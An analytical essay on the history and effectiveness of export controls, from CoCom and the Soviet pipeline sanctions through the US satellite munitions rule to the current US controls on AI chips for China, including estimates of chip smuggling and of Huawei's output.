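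The intelligence chiefs of the army, the navy and the Joint Staff dissented from the military conclusion. They agreed that the gain would probably be small in quantity, but thought it could be significant in quality. Both judgements could be right, because a small shipment of electron tubes hardly affects national output but may be all that a radar programme lacks. An earlier estimate in the State Department's records had listed electron tubes among the imports important to the bloc's military production. Between March and August 1954 the members cut the embargo list from 265 items to 170, which is consistent with both the agencies' advice and pressure from the allies.

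By 1979 Washington was no closer to measuring how much Western technology had helped the Soviet armed forces. OTA reported that most observers of the licensing process agreed it had helped, but not on how much or how far it mattered. They differed over Soviet intentions and over what the exported goods could do. The government had also never specified which military advantages the controls should protect, so nobody could check whether the controls had worked. When OTA asked whether anything would change without CoCom, the usual answer in Europe and Japan was "yes, but not much", because governments would still control weapons and the Soviet Union lacked the foreign currency to buy much more.

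The CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981), which other intelligence agencies endorsed, reached President Reagan on 21 November that year. Its analysts thought that existing controls had denied the Soviet Union very powerful computers but had not stopped it from illegally acquiring embargoed machines for making semiconductors. They thought a longer CoCom list would raise Soviet costs and cause delays, but probably would not keep out the items Moscow wanted most. They still expected wider, better-policed controls on military technology to slow the improvement of Soviet weapons by the late 1980s or early 1990s. They were sceptical of quick results and of the United States acting alone.

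Other officials estimated the size of the effect, though they had a stake in the answer. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated from documents leaked by a Soviet intelligence officer that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. That estimate suggests that CoCom was poorly enforced, but it is also some evidence that its aim was sound. If stolen technology helped Soviet engineers so much, making it harder to get must have slowed them to some degree.

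CoCom's best-known failure came to light in 1987. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make propellers too quiet for NATO's sensors to detect. Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment, and embargoes without common enforcement tend to break down in this way.

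Lind and Mastanduno think that the controls "likely mattered", and cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. But they think that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Managers had to meet quotas, so trying a new process was risky and brought little reward. By the time engineers had copied a Western chip, it was outdated. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns.

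OTA's report contains a rough test of this view. In most industries that had received substantial Western technology, the gap between the Soviet Union and the West had barely narrowed in 15 years. If the Soviet Union lagged even where the West sold to it, the embargo cannot be the main cause of the lag. But the test is weak for weapons, because the Soviet military had the best engineers and priority for supplies, so it could probably have used imports better than civilian factories could.

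### The Siberian gas pipeline

CoCom's members quarrelled most bitterly over a Soviet gas pipeline that the committee's lists did not cover. The pipeline, under construction in the early 1980s, was to run about 3,000 miles from Siberia to Western Europe. Hardt and Gold (1982) of the Congressional Research Service put its planned capacity at 40 billion cubic metres a year, which would triple Soviet gas exports to the region. European and Japanese firms were to supply the pipe and much of the equipment. American officials feared that the gas would earn Moscow billions of dollars, and a 1982 intelligence estimate, which RFE/RL later described, warned that dependence on Soviet gas would expose Western Europe to coercion by Moscow.

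The United States had tried to stop a Soviet pipeline before, in November 1962, when it asked NATO to block sales of large steel pipe for an oil line to Eastern Europe. It avoided CoCom because Britain would not have agreed to the plan there. The West German government forced its firms to cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan would not stop their firms from selling. The Soviet Union finished the line about a year late and expanded its own pipe industry in the meantime.

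When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of equipment for refining oil and for moving oil and gas. A few weeks earlier, CIA analysts had told him that if all the Western countries withheld oil and gas equipment for years, the Soviet Union might lose the equivalent of 2 to 3 million barrels of oil a day by the mid to late 1980s. They said the effect would be much smaller and would not last if the United States acted alone. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American licences, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

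The extension hit European companies such as Alsthom-Atlantique, a French firm that made turbine rotors to a General Electric design. Margaret Thatcher, whose country was in recession, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to fulfil their contracts despite the ban, and Washington responded by cutting several of the firms off from American goods.

The administration set no clear conditions for lifting the ban, as Henry Reuss complained that September when he chaired the Joint Economic Committee's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982) hearing. Some supporters did not want any. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* urged Washington to hold firm even if the situation in Poland improved, which suggests that the pipeline concerned the foundation more than martial law did. The exemption for grain is also a clue to motive.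 The CIA had said that an American food embargo would be as short-lived as an American equipment embargo, but that summer Reagan offered to extend an agreement on grain sales to the Soviet Union. One explanation is that he wanted farmers' votes. The administration's own was that buying grain used up Soviet foreign currency, while the pipeline would earn it.

The National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982) records a discussion between Reagan and his advisers on 9 November 1982 about how to end the sanctions. Secretary of State George Shultz thought that the sanctions had got the attention of the allies and the world, and had delayed the pipeline somewhat, though the intelligence agencies disagreed about the details. He did not want the sanctions still in force when the Soviet Union eventually finished the pipeline,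 because that would give "the appearance of failure". Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige complained that American firms were losing orders to European competitors. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some of the sanctions until the allies had made firm commitments, and doubted that they had promised much so far. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the choice was basically not a military matter.

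Four days later Reagan announced that the sanctions were over. In return, according to the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), the allies agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls and to coordinate their export credits. Shultz had admitted at the meeting that the improvements to CoCom were already under way, and Weinberger had said that the situation in Poland was getting worse. So Reagan lifted sanctions he had imposed over Poland without any improvement there, in exchange for promises from his allies.

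This makes the June extension look like an attempt to change allied policy. Reagan told the meeting that an American envoy had gone to Europe to negotiate common measures, and that the United States would not have needed its own sanctions if the envoy had succeeded. Reagan was speaking in private to people who knew the history, which makes it less likely that he was just justifying a retreat, though he might have been. On this reading the motive was instrumental, because the extension was meant to influence the allies and Poland was only the occasion for it. The December ban is harder to classify, because Reagan had been told that it would do little and may have wanted mainly to register a protest.

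### By-product, means or end

The pipeline quarrel is a good starting point for working out what allied unity meant to CoCom's members. They may have valued unity as an end in itself or as a means of making the embargo work, or it may have been a by-product of an embargo they wanted for other reasons.

The by-product reading is the weakest, because the embargo caused so much friction. In 1954 the intelligence agencies already called the controls a growing source of irritation with American leadership, and the quarrels of 1962 and 1982 were worse. CoCom did give its members a regular place to talk about trade with the East, which OTA thought would be the most important loss if CoCom closed, but they could have talked without an embargo.

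The evidence that Washington treated unity as a means is much stronger. The CIA advised in 1981 that American restrictions would achieve little without the allies. According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the United States accepted a shorter list than it wanted in return for better enforcement. An official who cared only about results would make that bargain, because a short list that every member enforces achieves more than a long one that half of them ignore.

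Some American decisions seem to put the alliance first. The Battle Act of 1951 required presidents to cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the bloc, unless doing so would clearly harm American security. No president ever cut the aid. OTA explains that Washington instead agreed to exceptions in CoCom and used them to justify continuing the aid. That protected the alliance but weakened the embargo. It would also have made sense to someone who wanted the embargo to last, because an ally that lost its aid might have left CoCom.

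The end of CoCom helps to separate the two readings. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the members closed CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and lets each government decide what to sell. If Washington had valued CoCom chiefly as a display of unity, it could have tried to keep it going, as it did with NATO. That CoCom ended so soon after its target disappeared suggests that it was mainly a tool against that target. The evidence is not conclusive, since NATO could display unity well enough without CoCom.

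Unity looks more like an end in itself for some of the other members. In 1954 they thought the controls did little to weaken Soviet power compared with the lost trade and trouble at home they caused. The intelligence agencies still predicted that none of them would risk a breach with Washington over the controls. At first they also had a financial reason to cooperate. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the members stayed for another four decades. Japan depended on American protection, and its membership was part of following Washington's lead. The embargo list also gave it a polite reason to refuse Chinese requests for sensitive goods. A government that stayed in the embargo to keep on good terms with Washington had an expressive motive.

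Governments that hid their membership from their own voters were not trying to impress them, so their display could only be for one another. Secrecy also made the embargo easier to keep, because few voters knew enough to object. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about a tenth of the members' total trade, and exceptions satisfied many of the firms that complained. Because the embargo caused members so little economic or political trouble, doubts about its effect were not enough to end it.

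### Lessons for today's controls

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for current American controls on technology for China: the list of controlled goods tends to grow, the target gets hold of the goods anyway, and enforcement sets allies against one another. They say the list grows because civilian technology is hard to separate from military technology, presidents turn to controls in every foreign crisis, and legislators compete to look tough.

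The record supports the second and third lessons better than the first. CoCom's embargo list had about half as many items in 1976 as in 1952. The count is a crude measure, since items can be broad or narrow. For two decades after the Korean War, the allies' vetoes and complaints kept the common list short, though American officials pushed for wider controls from the late 1970s. The growth that Lind and Mastanduno describe came mostly from Washington, which suggests that a committee whose other members have a veto can partly limit such growth.

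They describe several differences between CoCom and today's controls on China, most of which make controls harder now. The Soviet Union threatened Western Europe directly, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. No standing committee coordinates the controls, so Chinese firms have been able to stockpile goods between an American announcement and an allied one. Above all, Chinese companies are good at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, which Soviet factories were not.

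Today's chip controls also have some advantages over CoCom. In 1982 European firms could defy Washington and finish the pipeline, but allies now find it harder to refuse because almost every advanced chip depends on American software or tools. Soviet engineers could learn a good deal from a single stolen machine, while a company training large AI models needs thousands of chips and must keep replacing them. Smugglers can still move chips in quantity, as Lind and Mastanduno point out, but they have to do it again for every new generation.

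Lind and Mastanduno advise against founding a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly. Yet they count the lack of an institution among the weaknesses of the present controls. CoCom avoided much of the problem of openly choosing sides because it had no treaty and very little publicity. It is doubtful that governments could repeat this, since the United States now publishes the names of the Chinese firms it restricts and legislators in both parties want credit for the restrictions.

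## US export controls on commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

From March 1999 until late 2014, the United States classed commercial satellites as munitions, so a firm selling a television satellite abroad came under the same export rules as a firm selling missiles. No other country with a space industry controlled them as strictly. The other members of CoCom had been able to hold the United States to a shorter control list than it wanted, but they had no such check on controls it imposed alone.

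### From a rocket crash to a statute

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American firm Space Systems/Loral crashed into a hillside near Xichang, in south-west China. Chinese rockets had already destroyed two other American satellites, both made by Hughes. Insurers refused to cover more launches until outsiders had checked the Chinese investigation, so Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, chaired a committee of Western engineers to review it. The Chinese had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The committee's report named two other places where the fault might lie, and in May a Loral employee faxed it to the Chinese launch company without an export licence. Chinese engineers ran more tests and found the fault in one of those places.

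A Pentagon export official learned of the report from a trade newspaper that month, and the case went to the Justice Department. The case became a public scandal only on 4 April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported the investigation. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and in February 1998 President Clinton had cleared another Loral satellite for launch in China over the objections of Justice Department prosecutors. The Justice Department later found no impropriety in the approvals.

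Analysts disagreed about how much China had gained. Its Long March rockets share their boosters with its long-range missiles. Kan's chronology for the Congressional Research Service, *China* (2003), mentions at least three classified studies that reportedly found harm to American security. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, judged the harm marginal because the advice helped China find its mistakes sooner and made its rockets slightly more reliable, but did not improve their accuracy or range. The main concern in a 1998 government review was that Chinese engineers had seen Western methods of diagnosing failures.

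Congress acted before its inquiries were finished. On 20 May 1998, a day after the Speaker announced a committee to investigate, the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. In September, negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ban but kept a provision moving satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Clinton signed the provision into law on 17 October, and the investigating committee approved its report ten weeks later.

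The provision was part of the annual defence authorisation act, which presidents rarely veto. In Clinton (1998), *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, the president said he was "strongly opposed" to the transfer, but the same act paid for peacekeeping in Bosnia and missile defence. Congress had already used a defence bill to tighten controls on powerful computers, after American ones turned up in Russian and Chinese military laboratories. Legislators used one again in 2026 for their measures on AI chips.

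Lamb argues that the impeachment proceedings left Clinton too weak to resist. That may explain why he signed the law, but it explains the votes in Congress less well, because the House passed its ban almost four months before it published the independent counsel's report on Clinton.

The transfer was also an odd remedy for the Loral episode, because State had licensed the satellite that crashed. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* points out that the episode happened before Clinton gave Commerce control of the remaining commercial satellites later in 1996. The Hughes case of 1995 fits Congress's reasoning better, because a Commerce official had cleared what Hughes told the Chinese about that year's launch failure.

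### What changed for an exporter

Commerce weighed trade as well as security and worked to a 90-day timetable, while State looked mainly at security and foreign policy and had no deadline. Kan reports that congressional auditors found similar processing times at the two departments in 2001, so the difference in speed was smaller than exporters had feared.

*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* required the Defense Department to monitor every stage of a foreign launch, including technical meetings and any crash investigation, and to charge the exporter for it. The law exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies. It also required anyone helping to investigate a failed launch to get a separate State Department licence.

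The munitions rules, known as ITAR (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations), also applied to American parts in foreign products. Under Commerce's rules, a foreign product is usually exempt from American control if controlled American parts make up less than 25 per cent of its value, so a $100 million European satellite with $1 million of American parts could be resold to Brazil without American permission. Under ITAR, the same sale needed permission, however cheap the part. The rules also burdened universities. FYI's *ITAR Regulation of Research Satellites Generates Concern* (2001) describes astronomers' worries about working with foreign colleagues on research satellites.

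The change effectively banned launches of American satellites from China. Since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, an American satellite had needed a presidential waiver of sanctions to fly on a Chinese rocket. No president granted one for a satellite licensed as a munition, and the last four American satellites launched from China went up in December 1998 and June 1999 under older approvals.

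### How much business the rule cost

American satellite makers lost ground after the change, and The Foreign Service Journal (2025) blames the controls for the whole decline. The commonly quoted figures measure different things:

| What was measured | Earlier US share | Later US share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| World commercial satellite market | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) | The Foreign Service Journal |
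| Orders for geostationary satellites | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) | Kan, from the industry's trade association |
| Satellite components | 90% (1995) | 56% (1999) | Lamb |

Two of the three series start in 1995, more than three years before the rule took effect. The component share had already fallen 34 points by 1999, when the rule had been in force for less than ten months, so most of that drop must have had other causes. Lamb mentions new foreign competitors, an unfavourable exchange rate and European governments' support for their own space industries.

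The order figures fit the rule's timing better, but the number of orders is small. Going by the percentages, American firms won 19 of 25 orders in 1997 and 13 of 29 in 2000. At their 1997 share they would have won 22 in 2000, so they lost about nine satellites. The market then collapsed. In 2002 there were only four orders worldwide, so one contract could move a country's share by 25 percentage points. The collapse can explain much of the industry's lost revenue, but it can't explain a lower share unless American firms' usual customers cut back more than others.

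Testimony from the satellite industry also weakens its case. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Export Controls on Satellite Technology* (2009) records a hearing at which Patricia Cooper of the Satellite Industry Association said that, until a few years earlier, most satellites built anywhere had contained American parts. The added cost and delay therefore affected every manufacturer to some extent. A customer who bought from Europe in 2001 could reduce the American paperwork but not avoid it, so it is hard to blame the rule for most of the decline up to 2005.

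The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began to sell satellites without any American parts, which it advertised as "ITAR-free". By April 2009 it had sold at least six, first to customers in China and Hong Kong and later to customers in Indonesia, Egypt and Europe. These sales are the best evidence that the rule itself lost American firms business, because Thales had deliberately designed out American suppliers. Six satellites are only about a quarter of one year's orders around 2000, but with each one, every supplier of a replaced part lost a sale.

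Companies put the damage higher. At the hearing, a congressman cited a Defense Department survey in which the industry blamed the controls for more than half a billion dollars a year in lost revenue. Such estimates deserve some skepticism, since banks overstated the cost of the Dodd-Frank thresholds in the same way. A later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security found that many space firms did not understand the rules, so some may have given up sales they could have made.

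The rule applied to every American satellite maker at once, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the fall it caused. The Foreign Service Journal also reports that the American share later recovered to about 50 per cent, mainly because of other policies on commercial space. If other policies could raise the share that much, causes other than the rule could also have lowered it. The most defensible reading is that the rule caused less than half of the fall to 2005 and did most of its harm later, to small suppliers.

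### What the rule may have protected

In the defence act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked for a review of space export controls. The resulting report from the Departments of Defense and State, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (April 2012), concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list gave "no noticeable benefit to national security". In 2011 the Pentagon had reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and refused or returned 0.3 per cent, or about six. The finding is more credible because State was in effect arguing against its own authority, but the conclusion was expected, since the Obama administration had already committed itself to reforming export controls.

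There is still a good case that the rule protected something. The law targeted engineers' advice more than the satellites. Brad Sherman, who chaired the 2009 hearing, said that Congress had wanted to stop American firms from having a stake in the success of Chinese rockets. A firm that cannot launch from China has no reason to help repair a Chinese rocket. The monitors also seem to have done their job. The two departments counted more than 100 monitored launches between fiscal 2000 and early fiscal 2010 and knew of no unauthorised transfer of technology.

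China's launch record suggests that American knowledge of rocket reliability was worth protecting. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. With a 15 per cent chance of failure per launch, as before, such a run would have had about a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the rockets had almost certainly improved. But the run began before the law existed and continued after American help had ended. China may have needed only the advice it already had, or its own engineers may have made the improvements. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought that the American advice could improve future Chinese missiles, but it found no sign that the advice had been used in those already deployed and judged that help from other countries was probably more important.

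The munitions rules on re-export also stopped at least one sale, when China tried to buy a complete set of working European imaging satellites, because the satellites contained American technology. Larry Wortzel, a former military attaché in Beijing, told the 2009 hearing that China's army planned to use satellites to guide missiles at American aircraft carriers. He saw no reason to loosen the controls.

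These examples support strict control of launch advice and good imaging satellites, but not requiring a French company to get US permission to resell a television satellite with American connectors. The 2012 review recommended keeping launch advice and those imaging satellites on the munitions list and refusing satellite exports to China.

### Signs of motive

The law looks most instrumental in what it made officials do. The Pentagon set about hiring 39 engineers and other staff for licence reviews and launch monitoring. The State Department settled with Loral for $20 million in 2002, and with Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, for $32 million in 2003. *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1404* tightened security at launch sites a year after Congress passed the first law in October 1998. Legislators who wanted only publicity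 would not have needed to pass a second law.

US policymakers were much less careful about the larger ways China could get the technology. American insurers could still legally cover launches on Chinese rockets, as Sherman complained, even though insurers' demands had led to the 1996 committee. Lamb notes that the United States never made a serious effort to have its allies control commercial satellites as strictly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. Without such controls, Chinese customers could buy from Europe instead. An official determined to deny China the technology would have sought those allied controls first.

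The act's stated aims are broad and include a principle nobody could measure, that business interests must not come before national security. The act has no end date, and it required no review of whether the listed goods still mattered. Its exemption for allied launches reflects their lower risk, as an instrumental motive would predict, but covers only monitoring. The munitions listing applied to both Canada and China and made no exception for goods available elsewhere.

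The timing suggests that the tighter controls were a response to public attention, since officials had known about the Loral report for almost two years before it appeared in the newspapers. This is stronger evidence about the executive branch's motives than about those of Congress, because many legislators may have learned of the case from the press.

I have found no private record in which a legislator explains the vote. 

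Lamb quotes the journalist James Mann's portrait of William Triplett, a Senate aide who fed stories to reporters and officials to embarrass those who wanted better relations with China. Triplett's legislative aim was to stop Chinese arms sales, so his use of publicity was instrumental.

The people who wrote the monitoring rules seem to have wanted results. The blanket listing looks more like a public stand, though haste would have produced much the same text. Some of its breadth came from the State Department. According to Lamb, the department had resented losing satellites to Commerce and enthusiastically extended its control to components and basic research.

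### Why it lasted

Satellites were the only dual-use goods that the law required the government to treat as weapons. The president could take any other item off the munitions list once it became commonplace. When Clinton's staff drafted an order giving the Commerce Department a continuing role, the chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to warn him not to defy the law. Thirteen years later the Defense Department was still telling FlightGlobal, "We can't do any of this without legislation."

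Legislators had little reason to act. The losses fell on one small industry, and Lamb observes that its parent companies depended on defence contracts and did not want a fight. According to testimony at the House hearing, the space industry earned 90 to 95 per cent of its revenue from the US government by about 2007, so the largest firms could do without foreign customers. Small suppliers needed those customers but had less influence. Congress also reviews munitions exports, which gave the foreign affairs committees a power they would lose if satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control.

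Anyone who proposed a change risked looking soft on China. Sherman reminded colleagues in 2009 that the last time the executive branch had decided the matter, "we saw it explode in the headlines". Even a proposal that excluded launches in China could fail. In 2001 Howard Berman, a Democrat, and Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican who had accused satellite companies of betraying their country, proposed returning control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department, except for satellites to be launched in China. The House foreign affairs committee agreed, but the Armed Services Committee removed the proposal, and the bill never reached a vote.

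### Repeal, except for China

By 2012 the debate had turned to military concerns, the Armed Services Committee's own area of responsibility. Military officials were telling Congress that the controls weakened the suppliers on which American military satellites depended, and the Pentagon had signed a report calling the blanket listing useless. In May the House passed a defence bill that included a reform provision, but The Space Review reported that some people doubted, given past experience, that the provision would lead to any change that year.

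The provision survived, and Obama signed it on 2 January 2013 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2013. It restored the president's power to decide which control list satellites belonged on. It also barred exporting satellites and their parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there, unless the president waived the ban in the national interest and notified Congress. New regulations in May 2014 moved ordinary communications satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's control, but kept spy satellites and the most capable imaging satellites on the munitions list. Most of the changes took effect that November.

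Under the new rules a European company could resell a satellite to most of the world without a US licence if controlled American parts made up no more than 25 per cent of its value. This allowance did not apply to China, so a single American connector designed for satellites was enough to require a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

This was close to the two-tier system that Rohrabacher had asked for in 2009. Legislators could help exporters and stay tough on China in the same vote, an offer that should work when legislators keep a measure partly for show. The Pentagon's change of mind also mattered, since much the same offer had failed in 2001 without it. Helping a foreign company investigate a failed launch, as Loral had done in 1996, still required a munitions licence from the State Department.

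## US controls on AI chips for China: what they have achieved

Congress wrote the satellite controls into law and took fourteen years to undo them. The controls on AI chips are regulations, which officials can change without Congress and have changed almost every year since October 2022. These controls cover the chips used to train and run AI, and the machines and memory that Chinese firms would need to make such chips in China.

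### What the rules restrict, and for what purpose

The Commerce Department announced the first set of controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the aim as limiting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips used in military applications. Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls* lists Chinese supercomputers as another target. In a statement printed by DIGITIMES, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler said that China was also using these capabilities to watch its own citizens, and that the rules would send "a clear message" that American technological leadership was about values too. Sending that message is an expressive aim, while the other aims are instrumental.

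Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set a wider goal, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A small leak could defeat the goal of keeping chips from the Chinese army, because an army may need only a few thousand. A national lead depends instead on the total computing power each country has. Officials did not put a figure on either goal.

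The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The performance score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

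The A100, made by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same to its newer H100 to make the H800. Both calculated as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

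Officials closed this gap in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The new rule dropped link speed, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence (Hughes Hubbard, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*). It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the concern behind this test was that a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

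Three chips that each score 1,700 together match an A100. The density test covered any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. A chip scoring 1,700 needed a licence if its area was 200 square millimetres, a density of 8.5, but not if its area was 800 square millimetres, a density of 2.1. A seller could stay within the rule only by spreading modest performance over a lot of expensive silicon. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping chips somewhat below these limits to China.

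Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Licence needed |
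| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, but it exchanged data with its memory slightly faster. Neither rule limited memory speed, which is often the bottleneck when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. So the H20 was poor for training models but good for running them. By April 2025, when US officials began to require a licence to export it, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

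The October 2022 rule also required licences for sending tools to advanced Chinese chip factories and for Americans helping those factories. It covered some goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

US officials issued the chip rules without first publishing a draft, as they had done for the 2007 rule on military users. The 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is an interim final rule, which officials issue first and take comments on afterwards. This gave Chinese buyers less time to stockpile, but researchers have no list of products dropped from a draft to use for comparison.

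### China's share of the world's AI computing power

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would perform as many 8-bit operations. By that measure, the H20s China imported had as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than each of the five largest American cloud and internet companies. This excludes smuggled chips, which may add about 3 per cent of the world total, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. Neither counts computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules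 generally allow.

The fall in China's share over time does not by itself show that the controls worked. If China's stock of chips doubles while the world's triples, its share drops by a third even if nobody blocks a sale. American companies have been buying chips rapidly, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Even without controls, Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. However, some of them, such as Alibaba, have large profits from other businesses to spend.

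The price of smuggled chips is better evidence that the controls restrict Chinese buyers. Epoch AI reports that they can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could get enough of the same chips legally, although we cannot tell from the premium how many more they would buy if they could.

### How many chips get through

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the first careful estimates of diversion. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a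 third of China's AI computing power at that median, and more than half at the top of the range.

Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. The first was to add up the diversion alleged in indictments and press reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents including the chips missing in the Megaspeed affair, and then allow for undiscovered cases. The second was to multiply the number of sellers that reporters had found in China by the amounts they seemed to trade. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but both methods rely heavily on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

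The main unknown is what share of smuggling investigators detect. If they have found 250,000 smuggled chips, the true total is about 310,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.5 million at a rate of 10 per cent. Epoch AI allowed for that whole range of rates. Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

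Diversion on this scale undermines the aim of keeping advanced chips from the Chinese army more than the aim of maintaining the national gap in computing power. A military programme that needed 10,000 H100s could get them from less than 2 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips. The controls have therefore probably not kept advanced chips from the army, if it wanted them badly enough. The diverted chips do much less to close the national gap, since they equal about an eighth of what Google owns.

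### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and over the past year it has overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, and that the 2026 figures will be 1.5 million and 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of the estimate.

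*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published earlier by the Council on Foreign Relations, made a very similar forecast. It deliberately assumed a high output for Huawei, 800,000 chips in 2025, which was twice the highest public estimate at the time. It still put Huawei's computing power at only 5 per cent of Nvidia's that year and 4 per cent in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei did make that many chips but hardly gained on Nvidia.

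Sources disagree about how good Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, is. Epoch AI rates it at about half an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version between the H100 and its successor, the H200. Part of the difference probably comes from Huawei's use of 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not handle directly. The Ascend performs half as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 4-bit.

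The controls contribute to two shortages that hold Huawei back. The first is in advanced manufacturing. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million on the chips it makes for Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

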